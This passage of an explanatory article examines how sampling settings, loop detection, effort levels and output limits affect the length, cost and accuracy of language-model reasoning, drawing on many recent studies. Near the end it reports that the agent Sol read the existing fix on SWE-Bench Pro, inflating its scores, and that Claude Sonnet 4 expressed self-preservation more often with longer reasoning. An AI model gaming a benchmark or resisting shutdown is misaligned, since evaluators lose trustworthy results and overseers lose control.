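| Top-p, temperature 1.3 | 27.4% | 39.2% |
| Top-nσ, temperature 0.6 | 41.2% | 57.4% |
| Top-nσ, temperature 1 | 39.6% | 58.2% |
| Top-nσ, temperature 1.3 | 40.2% | 57.9% |

Roush and colleagues call greedy decoding the worst option on both sets, although their figures for top-p at a temperature of 1.3 are even lower. Greedy decoding fails because 50% to 61% of its traces end in a loop, compared with 3% to 21% for top-nσ. Top-p at 1.3 fails because it lets in too many unlikely tokens. At a temperature of 0.6, the choice between top-p and top-nσ made almost no difference.

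Individual models may differ widely from these averages. Most of the models were small, and both groups included R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which looped more than any other model in the table from Pipis and colleagues. A larger model might lose much less from greedy decoding.

On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.8-27B scored 61% to 64% with every sampling rule at temperatures up to 1. At 1.3, its score fell to 51% with top-p but stayed at 63% with top-nσ. Qwen3.6-27B behaved similarly.

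Penalising repetition directly can also reduce loops. Roush and colleagues tested a penalty called DRY on eight models that had to keep writing for 16,000 tokens. At a temperature of 1, it cut the share of texts ending in a loop from at least 95% to between 27% and 38%, but the quality of the writing barely changed. This wasn't a test of reasoning, but it suggests that penalising repetition doesn't help a model produce more useful text once it has run out of useful things to write.

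### Does a higher temperature always shorten traces?

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared greedy decoding with a temperature of 0.6 for two models, using 60 problems for each. Its table gives no unit for length, which is presumably measured in tokens.

| Model and test | Greedy: length | Greedy: accuracy | 0.6: length | 0.6: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
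| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 2,043 | 66.7% | 2,445 | 60.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, ProsQA | 2,800 | 95.0% | 2,724 | 97.2% |

Llama's traces grew by 20%, while the R1 model's shrank by 3%, which may be noise. The table can't show why they differ, because Llama is a chat-tuned model and the R1 model is a reasoning model, and they also took different tests (ProsQA is a set of planning questions). It does show that moving away from greedy decoding can lengthen traces. This makes sense for a model that rarely loops, if stopping is usually its most probable choice at the end of a solution, because sampling would sometimes make it continue instead.

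Heavily compressed models are at the other extreme. Compression, or quantization, stores each parameter with fewer bits, so producing each token takes fewer computing resources. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) compressed two Qwen3 models from 16 bits per parameter to 2. Before compression, the 32B model scored 93.0% on MATH-500 and the 8B model scored 92.4%.

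| Compressed model | Temperature | Accuracy | Traces with loops | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 60.6% | 28.8% | 10,248 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 65.0% | 18.0% | 7,325 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 16.0% | 94.6% | 30,140 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 17.2% | 90.2% | 28,814 |

A higher temperature shortened the larger model's traces by 29% but was not enough to fix the smaller one. The loops can also cancel out the time saved by compression, because a model that produces tokens faster but writes many times more of them takes longer overall.

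Alimaskina and colleagues had more success by detecting the loops. Their software checks for a sequence of 20 tokens that appears at least four times within the last 1,024. If the model has already given an answer, the software returns that answer. Otherwise, it starts again with the uncompressed model. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 17.2% to 74.2%, though much of the gain came from the uncompressed model, which often took over.

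### Making the end token more likely

Temperature changes the probability of every token, even if the only goal is to make the model stop. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) changed the score of just one token. They had found that in 87.5% of cases where a model reached the end of a repeated passage in a loop, the end-of-sequence token, which ends the whole reply, was among the five most probable tokens, but the model picked another.

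They call their method temperature scaling, which is a confusing name because the ordinary temperature stays as it was. The software replaces the end token's score with

$$z'_{\text{end}} = \frac{z_{\text{end}}}{T}, \qquad T < 1$$

and leaves all other scores alone. As an invented example, suppose that the end token has a score of 20, "Wait" has 22 and nothing else is likely. The end token's probability is 12%. Dividing only its score by 0.9 raises that to 56%. An ordinary temperature of 0.9 would divide both scores and *lower* it to 10%.

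If the end token's score is negative, dividing it by a number below 1 makes it more negative, so the model becomes less likely to stop. Adding a fixed amount to the score instead of dividing it would avoid this problem.

The method's formula changes the end-of-sequence token, not the closing think tag, although the paper's abstract describes the method as controlling when the thinking phase ends. A trace that stops at the end-of-sequence token has no separate answer after it. The table compares the method's accuracy and average length on MATH-500 with those of budget forcing.

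| Model | Unchanged | Budget forcing | End token more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on s1's data | 77.0%, 4,843 tokens | 77.2%, 3,591 tokens | 77.0%, 1,984 tokens |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80.6%, 5,870 tokens | 81.0%, 3,162 tokens | 81.1%, 2,616 tokens |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.2%, 4,078 tokens | 88.0%, 2,840 tokens | 89.0%, 2,547 tokens |

The method made replies 38% to 59% shorter with no loss of accuracy. Most of the reduction probably came from replies that were stuck in loops and would have been wrong anyway. If so, the method should shorten replies much less on a model that rarely loops.

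### Drawing several traces and keeping the short ones

Since lengths vary by chance, another option is to draw several traces for the same question and prefer the shorter ones. Zhang and colleagues found that wrong replies were longer on average than correct ones, but this could be because hard questions produce both long traces and mistakes. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *Don't Overthink It* by comparing traces for the same question, and found that the shortest trace was up to 34.5% more accurate than the longest.

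They turned this into a method called short-m@k:

1. Start $k$ traces for the same question in parallel.
2. Stop all of them as soon as $m$ have finished.
3. Take the most common answer among those $m$.

Suppose five traces would need 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 12,000 tokens. Ordinary voting runs all five to the end and uses 28,000 tokens in total. With $m = 3$, the software stops any unfinished traces at 4,000 tokens and uses 17,000. With $m = 1$, it stops them at 2,000 and uses 10,000. Traces stuck in a loop never finish first, so the method discards them.

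With $m = 1$, the method matched or beat ordinary voting when computation was limited, using up to 40% fewer reasoning tokens. With $m = 3$, it beat ordinary voting at every compute budget and took up to 33% less time. It still uses more computation than generating a single trace, because the unfinished traces use tokens too.

A trace may be short because the model found a good approach early. Cutting off a long trace can't give the model that approach, so the result doesn't mean that forcing a trace to be short makes it more accurate.

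### Which temperatures do developers recommend?

Developers usually suggest temperatures between 0.6 and 1, according to Arthur, who lists 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B and 1 for gpt-oss-20b. Qwen has since raised its suggested temperature to 1.0 for Qwen3.8-27B's traces. Pipis and colleagues say most developers recommend a fairly high temperature to avoid loops. Temperatures between 0.6 and 1 were also below the point at which top-p failed in tests by Roush and colleagues.

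The same temperature and top-p settings can give different results in different software. Roush and colleagues note that vLLM applies the temperature before top-p, whereas llama.cpp, another popular program for running open models, applies top-p first by default. At a temperature of 1, the order makes no difference. At 0.6, applying the temperature first concentrates the probability on fewer tokens, so top-p keeps a smaller set.

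## When is longer reasoning worth its tokens?

Longer reasoning is worth its tokens when it produces enough additional correct answers to justify the price of those tokens and the extra wait. It helps most on problems the model solves only some of the time. On problems the model already solves reliably, longer reasoning mostly adds cost, and on a few kinds of task it lowers accuracy.

### What does one more correct answer cost?

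The table uses results from Yang and colleagues, who tested models without a trace, with a full trace and with Mid-Think, the format that gives intermediate lengths. All figures are per 100 problems. The last column divides the extra tokens by the extra correct answers, both measured relative to the row above.

| Model and test | Setting | Correct answers | Tokens | Tokens per extra correct answer |
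|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench | no trace | 40.8 | 76,000 | |
| Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench | Mid-Think | 49.7 | 221,200 | 16,300 |
| Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench | full trace | 65.9 | 993,100 | 47,600 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MATH-500 | no trace | 87.2 | 89,800 | |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MATH-500 | Mid-Think | 92.0 | 300,700 | 43,900 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MATH-500 | full trace | 94.0 | 509,900 | 104,600 |

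On LiveCodeBench, Mid-Think adds 145,200 tokens and 8.9 correct answers, or about 16,300 tokens per additional correct answer. Moving from Mid-Think to a full trace adds another 771,900 tokens and 16.2 correct answers, or about 47,600 tokens per additional correct answer. Full traces average only 15,100 tokens per correct answer overall, which understates how many tokens the last correct answers take.

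Suppose that a token costs $p$ and a correct answer is worth $v$ more than a wrong one. Moving from an average length of $n_1$ and accuracy $a_1$ to $n_2$ and $a_2$ pays for itself if

$$v > p\,\frac{n_2 - n_1}{a_2 - a_1}$$

At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, moving up to Mid-Think on LiveCodeBench is worthwhile if a correct answer is worth more than 16 cents, and moving from Mid-Think to full traces is worthwhile above 48 cents. On MATH-500, the thresholds are 44 cents and $1.05. For someone who values a correct answer at 50 cents, full traces are therefore worth their price on the programming problems, but Mid-Think is the better choice for the mathematics.

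The last threshold is the least certain because it depends on a gain of 2 points on MATH-500, which is ten problems. If the true gain were five problems, each extra correct answer would take twice as many tokens.

Waiting can cost much more than the tokens. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* adds it to the bill as

$$C_{\text{full}} = C_{\text{API}} + \frac{w\,N}{3600\,r}$$

where $C_{\text{API}}$ is the provider's charge, $N$ is the number of tokens the model writes, $r$ is its speed in tokens per second and $w$ is the user's hourly wage. At 100 tokens per second, 47,600 tokens take about eight minutes. At the average American wage of $33.54 an hour, that is $4.43 of someone's time, compared with 48 cents for the tokens. The formula assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting, so it gives an upper estimate for anyone who can switch to other work, and the waiting term disappears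 for jobs that run overnight.

### Which problems benefit from more reasoning?

Without a trace, Qwen3-30B-A3B already solved 87 of every 100 MATH-500 problems, so most of the tokens in its traces went to problems that didn't need them. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, looked at this question by question. They drew 64 replies to each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500 from three Qwen3 models, and sorted the problems by how often each model got them right. To compare lengths across problems, they converted the length $L$ of each reply to

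$$z = \frac{L - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct replies to the same problem. A $z$ of zero is the usual length of a correct reply.

On easy problems, which the model answered correctly more than 75% of the time, accuracy was high at almost every length and dropped slightly for unusually long replies. On hard problems, answered correctly 25% of the time or less, accuracy was low at every length. Length mattered mainly for the problems in between, where accuracy peaked at or just below the usual length and was lower for shorter or longer replies. Tests on two Gemma models and R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave broadly similar results, though the pattern was less clear in some groups.

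For Qwen3-8B, the partly solvable group contained only 23 of the 500 MATH-500 problems. Of the others, the model solved 357 in all 64 replies and 21 in none.

A problem's group also depends on the model and how much it is allowed to reason. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on logic problems of increasing size. Moving from no reasoning to low effort raised accuracy by 20.6 points. Medium and high effort stayed nearly perfect up to a size of 1,024, where low effort had become less consistent. At a size of 2,048, even high effort failed on 35% of problems in one of two equivalent wordings.

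He and colleagues also used their finding in training. For each problem, they compared the accuracy of the shorter half of a model's replies with that of the longer half, then rewarded shorter or longer replies depending on which half had been more accurate. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 52.7% to 57.4%, and its average length fell from 11,078 tokens to 6,907. Reinforcement learning without the length reward produced much of this change, reaching 54.8% with 7,767 tokens.

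### Do long traces cause wrong answers?

Wrong answers often follow longer traces. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding from 2025 that wrong replies used 225% more tokens on difficult tests. But hard problems can cause both the longer traces and the mistakes.

Suppose a model gets 92% of easy problems right with traces of 2,000 tokens, and 40% of hard problems right with traces of 10,000. If halving every trace would reduce accuracy to 90% on the easy problems and 30% on the hard ones, then the extra length helps on both, even though the long traces are wrong far more often than the short ones.

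gpt-oss shows both patterns at once. In *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, raising the effort setting improved the results of both gpt-oss models. Yet both also used more tokens on the questions they got wrong.

He and colleagues compared several replies to the same question, which removes the effect of difficulty. But one objection, from a discussion on the forum LessWrong of *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, is that such comparisons don't account for a model getting stuck on one attempt. A model that makes an early slip may run into a contradiction, start again and finish with a long, wrong reply, in which case the slip caused both the length and the error.

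A better test is to change the length deliberately. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) did this by asking models for different amounts of reasoning, using effort settings for OpenAI's models and phrases such as "think harder" with a token budget for the others. Separately, it sampled five replies per question from each model without specifying a length, and ranked them from shortest to longest.

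The two methods sometimes gave conflicting results. On logic-grid puzzles, o3-mini did better at higher effort settings, but its naturally longer replies were less accurate than its shorter ones. On a counting task with five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest replies to 30% for its longest, but asking it to reason for longer did not cause a similar drop. In both cases, confusion could easily have made the replies longer.

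Asking a model to change its reasoning length isn't a perfect test either, because a phrase like "think harder" also suggests that the question is difficult, which could mislead the model when the question is trivial.

### Where does more reasoning waste tokens or do harm?

Longer reasoning is most clearly wasteful on simple questions. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked early reasoning models to add 2 and 3. On average, the models used 1,953% more tokens than chat-tuned models. One reply from QwQ-32B-Preview contained 13 solutions in 901 tokens, and the right answer appeared in the first 39. The later solutions included counting objects, checking by subtraction, and converting the numbers to binary and Roman numerals.

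Chen and colleagues measured the share of tokens a model used before first reaching the correct answer. For DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, the share was about half. In more than 92% of replies that contained a correct solution, the first solution was correct.

The paper concludes that later solutions add little, but up to 8% of the correct replies may still have depended on one. With R1's accuracy at 96.4%, that could be worth more than 7 points. The model also can't predict which checks will find a mistake, so some of the "wasted" half is needed to catch errors on other problems, though this argument is much weaker for a problem as simple as 2 + 3.

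*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) found similar waste in six open models. Between 41% and 74% of their reasoning came after the point of highest accuracy, and accuracy at the end was 6 to 13 points below that peak. Most of the later steps didn't change accuracy. The drop in accuracy is probably overstated, because the highest point on a noisy curve is partly luck and nobody could stop there without already knowing the answers.

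Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy when a question contains misleading material. In one task, Gema and colleagues tell the model that the user has an apple and an orange, add irrelevant statements about probability, and ask how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. It fell to about 80% when the distraction was snippets of Python code.

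This is better evidence of harm than a comparison of naturally long and short replies, because Opus 4 also got worse when Gema and colleagues asked it to reason longer. But they built the tasks to find such failures. The result also depended on the model, since OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning on the version with Python code. None of the models showed a comparable decline on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K.

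Several experiments from 2026 revisit the question with newer tests or models:

- *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the ranking of five replies by length. Without distractors, longer replies were less accurate on two tests and more accurate on two others. With strong distractors, they were less accurate on every test. The method can't rule out that confusion caused the length.
- *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) placed distracting instructions inside reference text. Turning thinking on made Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters worse at ignoring them, but helped larger models.
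- *CaveBench* (2026) tested physical reasoning from images on 200 questions with six steps each. Moving from low to high effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%.

The last two changed the setting deliberately, so they support the claim that more reasoning can do harm. *CaveBench* suggests that extra effort may help the model notice more details in an image without helping it interpret them correctly.

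More reasoning also can't supply information that a model failed to take in. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a visual test with 85 items, raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to extra-high multiplied the cost per item by nearly 100 but raised accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%. Claude Fable 5's accuracy didn't improve at 31 times the cost.

### How much do frontier models gain from higher effort?

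The gains from longer reasoning are often large in mathematics, science and programming. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* tested eight models from mid-2026, and the table shows accuracy for some of them. "Top" means the extra-high effort setting for the GPT-5.6 and Claude models and max for Kimi K3.

| Test | Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.3% | 75.7% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
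| AIME 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4% | 91.0% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.8% | 78.8% | 84.6% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench | Kimi K3 | not offered | 77.5% | not offered | 80.9% | 73.0% |

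On AIME, Sol makes nearly all its gain at the first step and has almost no room to improve above low effort. Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, keeps improving and at extra-high effort matches Sol at low. Raschka describes model size and effort as two separate ways to raise accuracy, and notes that a smaller model at high effort sometimes matches a larger one at low effort. Which is cheaper depends on the price per token and the length of the reasoning traces.

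Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Luna solved 19 more of them at extra-high effort than at low. Sol solved three fewer at extra-high than at high, gaining five tasks and losing eight. Each task was run only once, so such losses may be due to chance. In a follow-up with four runs on another programming test, they occurred about as often as chance would produce. A user who chooses the top setting still has no guarantee that it will solve every task a lower one solved.

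Some of the apparent gain from higher effort on agent tasks comes from looking up the answer. In SWE-Bench Pro, agents fix problems in real software, and the project history originally contained the correct fix. Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol scored 59.1% at both settings. Kimi K3 still improved in the corrected version, from 54.5% at low to 70.5% at max, although the test had only 44 tasks.

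Agents can also use far more tokens than a single reasoning trace contains. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models up to 30 million tokens per attempt, counting those they read, and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain over the budget evaluators usually allow.

| Test | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain (points) |
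|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

These curves cannot fall, because a task counts as solved once any submission is correct, even if the model later replaces it with a wrong answer. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission, results were lower on most tests. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only 12 problems. Still, a gain of nearly 12 points on two difficult tests is substantial, and the newer models generally made better use of the larger budgets.

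### How can an output limit distort the comparison?

In Verma's tests of Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with thinking off, only the limit on the reply changed.

| Limit in tokens | Accuracy | Replies cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

With thinking on and a limit of 256 tokens, the same model scored 8.4%, because the trace used up the whole limit. The test measured only which replies could finish, so comparing that score with 51.55% would wrongly suggest that reasoning makes the model worse at arithmetic.

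Raising the limit further, from 1,024 tokens to 4,096, changed seven of 1,319 answers and corrected none. The average reply grew only from 290 tokens to 293. A high limit therefore adds few tokens for a model that usually stops on its own, though in rare cases a reply gets stuck in a loop and uses the whole limit. Verma recommends raising the limit on a sample of problems until few replies are cut off and accuracy levels out.

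Token and time limits may have affected some of the results above. He et al. capped replies at 16,384 tokens, and the original Qwen3-4B averaged about 13,000 on AIME, so it probably hit the cap on many problems. Part of the benefit of their training may come from finishing within the cap. On Terminal-Bench, agents had a time limit, which could explain why Kimi K3 did worse at max effort than at high.

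### How much reasoning should a user choose?

If a program can check the answer, it makes sense to start at low effort and retry at the highest setting only after a failure. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* compared this approach with always using the highest setting. The typical saving was 25% on AIME and 42% on GPQA, with equal or better accuracy. On Terminal-Bench, Sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% and its cost fell by 17%. However, the approach was more expensive for four of the eight models on that benchmark. Some of the improvement comes from the second attempt and from a perfect checker, which most users don't have.

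Asking the model to choose its own effort level is a poor substitute for a checker. In the same experiments, it was not consistently better than choosing a level at random. A user with many similar tasks can instead run a sample of them at two or three settings and calculate how many extra tokens each additional correct answer takes.

Low effort is a sensible default for simple questions, especially when someone is waiting. When a prompt contains a lot of irrelevant text, removing that text is safer than having the model reason for longer. Difficult mathematics and long programming tasks justify high effort and a generous output limit, but the highest setting is justified only when results on the task itself show that it helps.

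Turning reasoning off may not save money for an agent. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, the agent averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Each call reprocessed the growing history, so turning reasoning off cost 4.6 times as much as low effort.

### What do readers lose when traces are short?

A trace that doesn't improve the answer is still useful to people who read it to find out why a model went wrong or whether it is behaving as intended. Gema and colleagues read long traces and learned how the counting task misled models. The models took up the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the details, a sequence that a one-line trace with the wrong number would have left out.

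Testing only at low effort can also miss behaviour that appears with more reasoning. In the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed self-preservation more often when it reasoned for longer.

A longer trace isn't necessarily more informative. A reader learns little more from 13 solutions to 2 + 3 than from the first one. Even a detailed trace may leave out something that influenced the answer. A record of an agent's actions provides separate evidence. Sol's commands showed that it was reading the existing fix, whatever its trace contained.

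A team that relies on reading traces could run a sample of its tasks at high effort to get longer ones. But a high-effort trace explains only the run that produced it, and the model may have reached its low-effort answer in a different way.
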